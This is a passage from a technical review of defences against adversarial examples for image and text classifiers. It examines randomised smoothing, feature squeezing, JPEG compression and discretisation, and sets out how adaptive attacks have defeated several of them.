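The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies are assigned to the same class, the lower bound on that class's share at 99.9% confidence is only $0.001^{1/n}$. The largest possible radius is about $1.5s$ with 100 copies, $2.5s$ with 1,000 and $3.8s$ with 100,000. (Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists a radius of 2 at $s = 0.5$, which exceeds this limit, so the noise level in that row is probably a misprint.) Horváth and colleagues reduced the average computation by up to 55 times by fixing the radius in advance and drawing more copies only when the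 first ones were inconclusive.

Certificates from sampling can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a Lipschitz network with billions of weights, argues that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the rate requires even more copies. The first point is fair for some uses, but deterministic certificates have failed too. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of a deterministic certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance were common. A frequent cause of such errors is an algorithm that approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and inflates the radius.

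An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Inside the certified radius, changing the image cannot make another class win, but it can bring the vote close to a tie, and a procedure that uses few noisy copies will then often abstain.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, so it gives weak protection against an attacker who can change every pixel value a little. For an image with 3,072 values, a radius $R$ covers changes of up to $R/55$ in each value. The common limit of 8/255 would need a radius of about 1.74, and Salman and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 models certified only 25% of images at 1.75. At the smaller limit of 2/255, they certified 68.2%, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%.

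Averaging over noise also blurs the boundaries between classes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as evening out jagged parts of the base classifier's boundary, which can remove errors. It can also remove real distinctions. If the base classifier assigns a strip of the input space to one class, with another class on both sides, the first class wins the vote at the strip's centre only if the strip is wider than about $1.35s$. With $s = 0.5$, any strip narrower than 0.67 disappears, whether it came from a mislabelled example or a real distinction between classes. Larger images lose less because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Averaging blocks of pixels to shrink a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 divides the noise in each pixel by four, so a designer can use more noise at high resolution before the classes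 become indistinguishable.

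## How feature squeezing works and how well it has held up

Unlike randomised smoothing, feature squeezing has no certified robustness guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental. It did well in early tests, where the attacker did not know about it, but much worse against attackers who planned for it or used stronger attacks.

### Rounding and smoothing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. Their simplest squeezer reduces colour depth. An ordinary image stores each colour channel of a pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. To reduce a value $x$ between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, the squeezer computes

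$$\frac{\operatorname{round}\big(x\,(2^i - 1)\big)}{2^i - 1}.$$

For example, at 1 bit the multiplier is 1, so a pixel with $x = 0.62$ rounds to 1. At 4 bits the multiplier is 15, and $0.62 \times 15 = 9.3$ rounds to 9, so the pixel becomes $9/15 = 0.6$. If an attacker moves the pixel by 0.03, to either 0.59 or 0.65, it still becomes 1 at 1 bit. At 4 bits, 0.59 still becomes 0.6, but 0.65 becomes $10/15$, or about 0.67, which more than doubles the attacker's change.

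Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. If a 3-by-3 window contains eight values near 0.2 and a single value of 1, the median is near 0.2, so the bright pixel disappears. The edges of objects mostly survive. Because it removes isolated outliers, median smoothing is suitable against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, while rounding is better suited to small changes spread over many pixels.

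Non-local smoothing compares the small patch around a pixel with other patches in a larger area and averages the similar ones. Random noise tends to cancel in the average, leaving the pattern the patches share. An attacker's change isn't random, so it may not cancel.

### Classifying the squeezed image or detecting an attack

A system can use a squeezer to correct predictions by classifying only the squeezed image. Xu and colleagues advise against relying on this alone. If a classifier rounds its inputs to 1 bit, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees uniform grey, but rounding turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

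They instead proposed squeezing as a way to detect attacks. The model classifies both the original image and the squeezed one, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to get a score from 0 to 2. If the probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1 on the original image, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the squeezed one, the score is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. A detector with several squeezers uses the largest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold.

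Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in their training set would exceed it. Setting up the detector therefore requires no adversarial examples, but it works only if squeezing changes the model's predictions much more on adversarial images than on legitimate ones.

### Results against attackers unaware of the defence

The main evaluation used eleven attacks on three datasets: the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet. The attacks included single-step and repeated gradient attacks, and searches for the smallest successful change, measured by Euclidean length, by the largest change to a pixel or by the number of pixels altered. The attacker knew the model but not the squeezer. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. Averaged over the attacks, classifying the squeezed image gave these results:

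| Dataset and squeezer | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, none | 13.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, 1-bit colour | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit colour | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-by-2 median | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local smoothing | 53.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, none | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit colour | 52.1% | 68.0% |
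| ImageNet, 2-by-2 median | 68.1% | 65.4% |

(With median smoothing on ImageNet, accuracy is higher on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones because the attacked set contained only images that the model had originally classified correctly.)

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On MNIST, reducing images to 1-bit colour restored accuracy to 100% against one attack that limits the change to each pixel, but left it at 0% against another that alters only a few pixels.

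The best detectors combined two or three squeezers. They caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33% of legitimate images. These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues picked the combination that did best against the same attacks. The CIFAR-10 detector caught only 20.8% of examples from the single-step attack. When Xu and colleagues lowered its false-alarm rate to 1.28% to compare it with another detector, it caught 61.88% of all successful adversarial examples.

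A separate short paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), tested a detector with one squeezer, a 2-by-2 median filter. It used three attacks by Carlini and Wagner, which search for small changes under different measures of size. The detector was 98.80% accurate on MNIST and 87.50% accurate on CIFAR-10. These figures are the share of correct decisions on a test set that was half legitimate and half adversarial, not the share of attacks detected. The CIFAR-10 detector caught 95.27% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 20.27% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, if one input in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 5% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

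Xu and colleagues attributed the false alarms to the CIFAR-10 model, which classified only 78.3% of unaltered images correctly and often gave unstable predictions. The stronger model in their main evaluation did produce far fewer false alarms, but the threshold there was also stricter.

### Whether a smaller space of images explains the results

Xu and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a theory, that squeezing shrinks the space of perturbations open to an attacker. Rounding to 1 bit leaves each greyscale pixel with two possible values instead of 256. This helps on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white. A change of 0.3 cannot push a pixel across the cutoff of 0.5 if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

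But the smaller set of possible images may still include some that fool the model. There are still $2^{784}$ possible 28-by-28 images in pure black and white. The argument is also weaker for colour photographs, whose pixel values are more spread out. With 4 bits, the permitted values are about 0.067 apart. If the original values are spread evenly between them and an attacker raises every pixel by 0.01, rounding removes the change in 85% of the pixels and enlarges it to 0.067 in the other 15%. The average change is still 0.01, so a score that is a weighted sum of many pixels would typically change about as much as it would without the squeezer.

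On photographs, rounding may work mainly by disrupting a finely tuned change rather than removing it, which would fit the results. Xu and colleagues say the squeezer works so well against the Carlini/Wagner attacks partly because those attacks change the image as little as possible. They suspect it does badly against the single-step attack because that attack makes larger changes.

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) proposes that compression can make a model *easier* to fool by reducing its decision space. It compares attacks on ordinary images with attacks on images already compressed with JPEG or another method. The comparison is meant to hold the size of the attack fixed, but the paper's default settings allow a single-step change of 0.01 to ordinary images and 0.02 to compressed ones. With those settings, part of any extra damage could come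 from the larger change.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation", but argued that it makes the attacker's task much harder. An altered image must both fool the model and produce similar outputs before and after squeezing.

### Results against stronger and adaptive attacks

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested squeezing against an attacker who knew about it. Against individual squeezers, they found adversarial examples for 99% to 100% of the images they tried. Against a detector that combined rounding with median smoothing, they succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean size of the successful changes was:

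| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced colour depth (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2-by-2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing had almost no effect on how large a change the attacker needed to make. Reduced colour depth and the combined detector both forced larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 these were still tiny. A change of length 0.601, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, alters each by about 0.011. On MNIST the changes were more noticeable, since a length of 4.76 is enough to turn about 23 pixels from black to white.

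The CIFAR-10 column also suggests that the attack did not find the smallest changes that would work. An image that gets past the combined detector has to fool the model and produce nearly the same output after rounding, so it will almost always fool the model when rounding is the only defence. Yet the changes that defeated rounding alone were larger on average than those that defeated the combined detector. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates the protection that rounding gives.

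Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular class. They objected that many of the altered images were unrecognisable. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images.

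These results are weak evidence that the detector is robust, although it is fair to insist on a limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a genuine picture of a different digit, which the detector would accept about 96% of the time, so an unlimited attack that succeeds only 68% of the time is missing examples that certainly exist. Xu and colleagues also appear to have obtained the 1% figure by trimming the unlimited attack's changes rather than running a new attack within the limit.

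Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same models and thresholds as Xu and colleagues. They ran stronger versions of existing attacks, without designing one around the detector, and succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, one attack that sought any wrong class always succeeded, and its largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.07. On MNIST, the most successful attacks changed some pixels by more than 0.9, so these results do not refute the claim about a limit of 0.3.

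*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers the use of squeezers to correct predictions, not to detect attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed or used as baselines on ImageNet, including reduced colour depth and JPEG compression, and got past all of them. Even with the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% and the attacker always obtained the chosen class, with a typical change of 0.05 per pixel value.

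### Why a missing gradient does not mean safety

Gradient masking did not affect the early tests, because the attacker computed gradients on the model without the squeezer. When an attacker targets the model and the squeezer together, however, the zero slope of a rounding step can make a gradient attack fail even though adversarial examples exist.

A classifier that takes a single pixel $x$ as input might compute the score $\operatorname{round}(x) - 0.5$ and return class A if the score is negative and class B otherwise. At $x = 0.45$ the score is $-0.5$ and its slope is zero, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow, yet raising the pixel by 0.06 changes the class. A second classifier could use the score $x - 0.5$, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. Both classifiers have the same decision boundary, so the same changes to the pixel fool both, but only the second has a gradient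 that an attacker can follow to the boundary.

A squeezer's output can jump near a point where its gradient is zero, so the zero gradient is not evidence of the low sensitivity that a Jacobian penalty is meant to produce. An attacker can also avoid the squeezer's gradient, for instance by finding an adversarial example for a similar model without a squeezer and submitting it to the defended model.

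Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They call the gradients *shattered* when the cause is a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially.

They also list signs that an evaluation may be suffering from gradient masking:

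- Single-step attacks do better than repeated ones.
- Attackers without access to the model's gradients do better than attackers with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Success does not rise when the attacker may make larger changes.
- Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time.

The 68% success rate against the MNIST detector fits the last of these signs. None of them is conclusive, but each is a reason to distrust a high robust accuracy until someone has tried a better attack.

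### JPEG compression and thermometer encoding

JPEG compression also squeezes an image by rounding, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of individual pixel values. It separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds each strength, usually more heavily for the finer patterns, which people hardly notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues argued in *SHIELD* (2018) that this removes adversarial changes because they tend to add fine detail.

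They reported that compression eliminated up to 98% of attacks on ImageNet when the attacker knew the model but not the defence. They also suggested that the non-differentiable rounding would make it hard for an attacker to adapt. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG against adaptive attacks, using a residual network on ImageNet, in *Keep It Real*. Accuracy was 5.19% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and 0.24% at 8/255.

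Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. All the values between two neighbouring cutoffs get the same code, as in rounding. The model has to be trained on the encoded inputs, whereas a squeezer can be added to a finished model.

The original evaluation on CIFAR-10 reported robust accuracy of 50% with perturbations limited to 0.031, and 80% when the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. An ordinary adversarially trained model kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made it less robust. They also pointed to a warning sign in the original results, where adversarial examples made for a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack had.

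### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Feature squeezing is still a common baseline for new detectors. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established methods of its kind, but notes that attackers can design examples to avoid it. *KoALA* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, found that squeezing caught few examples from a single-step attack or a Carlini/Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, in sharp contrast to the high detection rates of 2017. However, a baseline's settings can greatly affect its results. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a single median filter and sets its threshold for a 20% false-alarm rate, four times the original target.

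Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, compared six kinds of preprocessing on three networks. The attacker made a very small single-step change to each image and did not know about the defence, so the test should have been easy for the defence. Rounding pixel values to 4 bits restored the correct class for 52.23% of attacked images on ResNet50, 16.30% on MobileNetV2 and 0.20% on EfficientNetB0. The last two are compact networks for phones and cameras that process each feature channel separately before mixing the channels. Mukta and colleagues attribute the failures to this design, but comparing three networks cannot establish the cause.

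They also claim that nobody had tested such preprocessing on networks of this type, but Xu and colleagues used a MobileNet as their ImageNet model in 2017. That model had already shown a similar weakness, since 4-bit colour restored its accuracy to only 5% against the single-step attack, compared with 82% to 84% against a Carlini/Wagner attack.

Mukta and colleagues suggest using the preprocessing for detection instead, because it changed many predictions on clean images while correcting almost none on attacked ones. With a 5-by-5 median filter, for example, EfficientNetB0 lost 44.8 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the filter corrected none of its predictions on attacked images. But feature squeezing needs the model's output to change more on attacked images than on clean ones. If the outputs on attacked images hardly changed, a detector that flags large differences between the outputs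 with and without preprocessing would mostly reject legitimate images. Mukta and colleagues did not test the detector.

Simple preprocessing can still stop an attack that was not designed to evade it. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that find the right place to click on a screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen location to below 5%, with some loss of clean accuracy. The paper states that these results do not establish robustness against an attacker who plans for the preprocessing.

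The most promising recent results come from neural networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, some of which fill in realistic texture where the original detail has been lost. Räber and colleagues tested these networks under adaptive attacks on ImageNet. The two most robust kept about 21% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.24% for JPEG. In the two designs with adjustable realism, more realistic images gave higher robust accuracy.

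Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain this result. These compressors, unlike rounding, have gradients that an attacker can compute, which supports their argument. However, their attacks took only ten steps by default, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000. A longer attack might reduce the 21% further.

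## Whether non-differentiable preprocessing fits a theory of regularisation

Feature squeezing counts as regularisation if a theory that explains regularisers also covers its rounding step. Theories based on derivatives do not cover it, but a theory based on which functions a model can compute does, as long as the model learns from squeezed inputs. Feature squeezing's weak record against adaptive attackers does not rule it out as regularisation, because ordinary regularisers such as weight decay do not stop those attackers either.

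### Why derivative penalties fail

Let $q$ be the squeezer and $f$ the network that receives its output, so that the whole system computes $f(q(x))$. By the chain rule, the system's Jacobian is

$$J_{f \circ q}(x) = J_f(q(x))\, J_q(x).$$

A rounding step $q$ is constant between its cutoffs, so its Jacobian $J_q(x)$ is zero unless some pixel lies exactly on a cutoff, where the derivative does not exist. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the network $f$ applied to the rounded input is $J_f(q(x))\,J_q(x)$, which is also zero wherever $J_q(x)$ is zero, for any differentiable $f$. Adding a penalty on this Jacobian to the loss therefore has no effect on training.

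A designer could instead penalise $J_f(q(x))$, the Jacobian of the network alone. This is not zero, but it measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the rounded image, which changes only in discrete steps. With 1-bit rounding, the network's output could be flat near pixel values of 0 and 1 but rise steeply between them, and the penalty would miss the rise.

The noise penalty has a related problem, since its derivation starts from a Taylor series. Camuto and colleagues state their theorem for infinitely differentiable functions. For a rounded input, the series has only its constant term, so it predicts that small noise has no effect. Suppose a single pixel goes through 1-bit rounding and the network multiplies the result by a weight $w$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a pixel at 0.45 crosses the cutoff of 0.5 on 31% of draws. The output jumps between 0 and $w$, with a variance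 of about $0.21w^2$, compared with $0.01w^2$ without rounding. For a pixel at 0.1, the noise would have to exceed four standard deviations to cross the cutoff, so the variance is almost zero.

Noise added before a squeezer still acts as a penalty, because the expected squared error still splits exactly into the squared error of the average output and the variance of the output. This split does not require derivatives. The variance term penalises differences in output between neighbouring rounded values, weighted by how often the noise pushes the input across a rounding cutoff.

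The system also has no finite Lipschitz constant, unless the network ignores the jumps. Squeezing to 1 bit turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, which enlarges a difference of 0.02 by a factor of 50. For 0.499 and 0.501 the factor is 500, and it grows without limit as the two values approach the cutoff. A change from 0.1 to 0.4 disappears, because both values become 0. Squeezing can therefore enlarge some perturbations even though it removes others, whereas a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot enlarge any.

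Taken literally, this objection would apply to every digital image classifier. Xu and colleagues point out that neural networks treat their inputs as continuous, although computers store them as discrete values. With the usual 256 levels, the smallest possible change to a stored value is 1/255 of the full range, so 1-bit rounding can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 255, which is finite but far too large to certify anything useful.

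The size of the jumps matters more than their existence. If the levels are $\Delta$ apart, rounding moves each value by at most $\Delta/2$. For an image with $d$ values and a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, this gives

$$\lVert f(q(x)) - f(q(x')) \rVert \le L\big(\lVert x - x' \rVert + \Delta\sqrt{d}\big).$$

With 4-bit colour and 3,072 values, $\Delta\sqrt{d}$ is about 3.7. An attack of length 0.5 is much smaller, so the bound gives almost no information about it.

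The objection that noise at inference can't regularise a network whose weights are already frozen also applies to a squeezer attached to a finished network. Xu and colleagues intended squeezers to be used this way, and they keep the squeezed values on the original scale from 0 to 1 so that an existing network can accept them.

### Cells of merged inputs

A squeezer divides the possible inputs into cells, each containing all the inputs that it maps to the same result. The output of $f(q(x))$ is constant on every cell, whatever the weights of $f$. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 1-bit rounding reduces $256^{784}$ possible inputs to $2^{784}$. Each cell contains $128^{784}$ of the original images. (Xu and colleagues describe the squeezed space as 1/128 of the original size, which is true of a single pixel.)

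A squeezer places a hard restriction on the functions the system can compute, which fits some of the wider definitions of regularisation well. Hernández-García's thesis defines explicit regularisation as a reduction in this set of functions. Kukačka and colleagues allow a designer to impose assumptions about the mapping "in a hard or soft manner". Their table pairs a layer with few units, which they call a hard bottleneck, with the Jacobian penalty, which they call a soft one. Both express the assumption that the data vary in only a few ways. A squeezer resembles the hard bottleneck, although it limits the precision of each value instead of the number of values.

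Data augmentation connects squeezing more closely to penalties. Suppose that, instead of squeezing each training image, we replace it with a random image from the same cell (the set of images that the squeezer maps to the same result) and keep the label. The average squared error is then the squared error of the model's average output over the cell plus the variance of its output within the cell. Increasing the weight on that variance without limit would force the output to be constant on the cell, as squeezing does. Squeezing during training is therefore the limiting case of a penalty that involves no derivatives.

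Squeezing restricts the network less than the reduction in possible inputs suggests. A flexible network can still assign any label to a training image that shares its cell with no other training image. MNIST has only 60,000 training images for $2^{784}$ cells, so squeezing does little to prevent memorisation. It also doesn't limit how much the output can change from one cell to the next.

### Training behind the squeezer

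If the network trains on squeezed images, the error for each example is $E\big(f_w(q(x_i)), t_i\big)$, and the squeezer affects which weights training finds. When the squeezer maps examples with different labels to the same image, the network gives them the same output and cannot fit both labels. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one-pixel images in which one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 sends both classes to 1, so no choice of weights can separate them.

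There is no such compromise when the network is frozen. The system gives every image in a cell the network's output for the rounded image, and that rounded image may look unlike anything in the training set. The combined function is constant on each cell, but it was not chosen to fit the data under that restriction.

Chen and colleagues compared the two cases. Their attack computed predictions with the true rounding step and gradients with the slope of a smooth approximation, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced. In the table, each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs.

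| Dataset and limit per pixel value | Levels per channel | No squeezer | Squeezer on a frozen network | Network retrained on squeezed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 99.2%, 0% | 98.8%, 75.4% | 99.1%, 80.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 91.2%, 0% | 77.2%, 38.1% | 86.4%, 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 95.0%, 4.2% | 83.7%, 9.1% | 92.3%, 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32 | 95.0%, 4.2% | 94.4%, 4.5% | 94.8%, 6.1% |
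| GTSRB, 8/255 | 8 | 97.4%, 7.8% | 95.1%, 18.3% | 95.4%, 18.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with eight levels, retraining tripled the accuracy under attack and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. This is good evidence that the restriction can affect learning, as a regulariser does. On the traffic signs, however, retraining made almost no difference. The retrained networks also had more training than the frozen ones, and a better attack might lower any of these figures.

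The number of values an attacker can push across a cutoff partly explains the pattern. If the values in a photograph are evenly spread, an attacker who can change each one by at most 2/255 can push about 11% of them across a cutoff when there are eight levels, and about 49% when there are 32. With fewer levels, the attacker can change fewer values, but each change is larger.

Squeezing added little to the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under a stronger attack, with a limit of 8/255, from 45.5% to 46.8%. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the permitted colours from the data, for instance by repeatedly taking the most common colour and discarding similar ones. With 300 such colours on CIFAR-10, an ordinary frozen network kept 7.6% accuracy under the weaker attack and a retrained one kept 20.5%, no better than rounding to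 eight levels.

### Certificates from counting cells

Because the output is constant within each cell, one can certify a prediction without measuring any slope. Chen and colleagues list the rounded values each pixel could take after a change within the attacker's limit, then run the network on every combination. If the network gives the correct class each time, no attack within the limit can succeed.

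The method works when few pixels are near a cutoff. On MNIST, it certified 96.43% of test images against changes of 0.1 per pixel. At 0.3 it certified only 4.31%, because 95.67% of images had more than $2^{25}$ combinations, the most that Chen and colleagues would check for changes of that size. Judging by its clean accuracy of 98.1%, the network had probably undergone adversarial training, so these results are not due to the squeezer alone.

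They also proved a result for idealised images whose pixels cluster around a few well-separated colours. If the squeezer has learned those colours to within a distance $\nu$, and they are more than $16\nu$ apart, an attack of up to $5\nu$ per pixel cannot move any pixel to a different colour. The network then only has to tolerate errors of up to $\nu$ in the learned colours. MNIST comes close to this ideal, but the colours in photographs do not form separate clusters.

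Chen and colleagues measured how hard a dataset is to defend by counting the cells within the attacker's reach. In the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels could change cell, which allows $2^{47}$ combinations. They report 47 combinations, but that is the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, the median was $300^{276}$. They argue that an accurate system needs small cells, so many cells lie within reach, and an ordinary network is likely to misclassify at least one.

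This is a plausible explanation of why squeezing a frozen network fails on photographs, but the number of cells within reach is not enough to establish it. A network that gave every image the same class would have just as many cells within reach, yet it would be impossible to fool. Robustness depends on whether the network treats neighbouring cells alike, and training it on squeezed images can change that. The number of cells mainly measures how hard it is to certify the system by checking every case.

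Their one-pixel illustration has a similar weakness. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. Coarse rounding merges the classes, while fine rounding still lets an attacker move between cells. But the true labels change over such tiny distances that no accurate classifier could be robust, with or without a squeezer.

### Averaging a step over noise

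Adding noise before the rounding step and averaging the results restores a finite slope. Let $g(x)$ be 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average is the probability that the noisy value exceeds 0.5:

$$\bar g(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5}{0.25}\right).$$

This function is smooth, and its steepest slope, at $x = 0.5$, is $1/(0.25\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 1.6. The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 now give 0.484 and 0.516. The input difference of 0.02 produces an output difference of 0.032, compared with 1 without the noise.

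A smoothing guarantee can still hold when the preprocessing is non-differentiable. If the noise comes before the squeezer, the squeezer becomes part of the base classifier, which may be discontinuous, and the usual certified radius applies to the whole system.

The missing derivative still matters to an attacker. The step has a slope of zero on almost every noisy draw, so averaging its gradients gives zero, although the averaged function may have a slope of 1.6. Salman and colleagues tried estimating the gradient with the slope formula from the smoothing proof, which doesn't require differentiating the classifier. The resulting attack was quite weak, which they attribute to the estimate's high variance.

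### Randomised discretisation

The standard radius makes no use of the fact that the base classifier contains a squeezer. Zhang and Liang (2019) use this fact in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of a few colours sampled from the image, and passes the result to a frozen network.

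The proof compares the random images produced from the original with those produced from the attacked version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart and is zero when they are identical. If the divergence is less than half the square of the correct class's lead in the vote, the correct class still wins on the attacked version. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the lead is 0.8, so the result holds if the divergence is below 0.32.

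Discretisation helps because applying the same operation to two random images cannot make them easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality). Suppose an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, and the defence adds noise of standard deviation 0.15. The divergence between the noisy original and the noisy altered pixel is about 0.22. If the next step rounds the pixel at 0.5, the noise carries it past the cutoff on fewer than 0.4% of draws, whether or not the attacker has changed it, and the divergence falls to about 0.0025. For a pixel raised from 0.45 to 0.55, rounding reduces the divergence only to about 0.14.

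These contributions add up over the pixels. With noise alone and 784 pixels, the method cannot certify changes above about 0.005 per pixel, even if the vote is unanimous. This limit is low partly because the proof is loose. For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise of standard deviation $s$, it gives a Euclidean radius of $0.8s$, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives $1.28s$. A squeezer can still contribute to a guarantee under this argument, because it makes harmless changes nearly undetectable to the network behind it.

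On MNIST, the defence kept 94.4% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Zhang and Liang also report that, when they shrank the images first, certified accuracy exceeded the undefended network's accuracy under attack at every limit. The certified result is hard to reconcile with their stated settings, because at a limit of 0.1 their formula's allowance for sampling colours from the image is about 22, far above the maximum useful divergence of 0.5. The certificates at that limit presumably used colours fixed in advance or a tighter calculation.

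They also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy at each limit was as follows:

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then the nearest colour | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise, then a smooth blend of the colours | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding alone did almost nothing, while adding noise and then discretising more than doubled the accuracy of noise alone at the largest limit. Blending the colours smoothly (last row) makes the system differentiable, yet it was about as robust as choosing the nearest colour, so the protection in this experiment did not depend on a missing derivative. The protection may still be overstated, because each attack took only ten steps, although every step averaged 100 gradients. Zhang and Liang also made the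 attacks on the nearest-colour version by attacking the blended one.

The ImageNet certificates covered only changes smaller than a tenth of one grey level, and no stored image can change by so little. High resolution is a general problem for smoothing when the attacker may change every pixel. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) cites a finding that the largest certifiable change per value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. By that rule, the largest certifiable change would be about 18 times smaller for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels than for an MNIST image. Discretisation reduced the KL bound on ImageNet to about a third of the bound for noise alone, which was not nearly enough to compensate for the higher resolution.

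### Discrete inputs in text

Text is discrete even before preprocessing, although a language model converts it into embeddings. One cannot add 0.1 to a word, and an attacker who swaps a word for a synonym jumps from one embedding to another. Training can penalise derivatives with respect to the embeddings, but this penalty concerns small movements, most of which do not correspond to any word.

Masking, which replaces a word with a blank marker, can act as a squeezer. If a system always masks the fifth word, all sentences that differ only in that word fall in the same cell and must get the same prediction. Paraphrasing would do the same if it rewrote all sentences with the same meaning in one standard form. But a real paraphraser may turn a small change in wording into a different paraphrase, much as rounding enlarges a small change at a cutoff.

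*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines masking with noise. The system adds Gaussian noise in the network's hidden layers, because it cannot be added to the words. It then masks the words whose embeddings most affect the loss, on the assumption that an attacker would have changed those. It does both during training and at inference, so the masking affects the weights. Moon and colleagues call the masking a natural regularisation, since it forces the model to rely on the surrounding words.

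They also show that predicting from a masked sentence amounts to a weighted average over the words that could fill the gap:

$$p(y \mid m) = \sum_{v} p(y \mid m, v)\, p(v \mid m),$$

where $m$ is the masked sentence, $y$ the class and $v$ a possible word. If the likely words are synonyms of the original, this resembles defences that vote over sentences with synonyms substituted.

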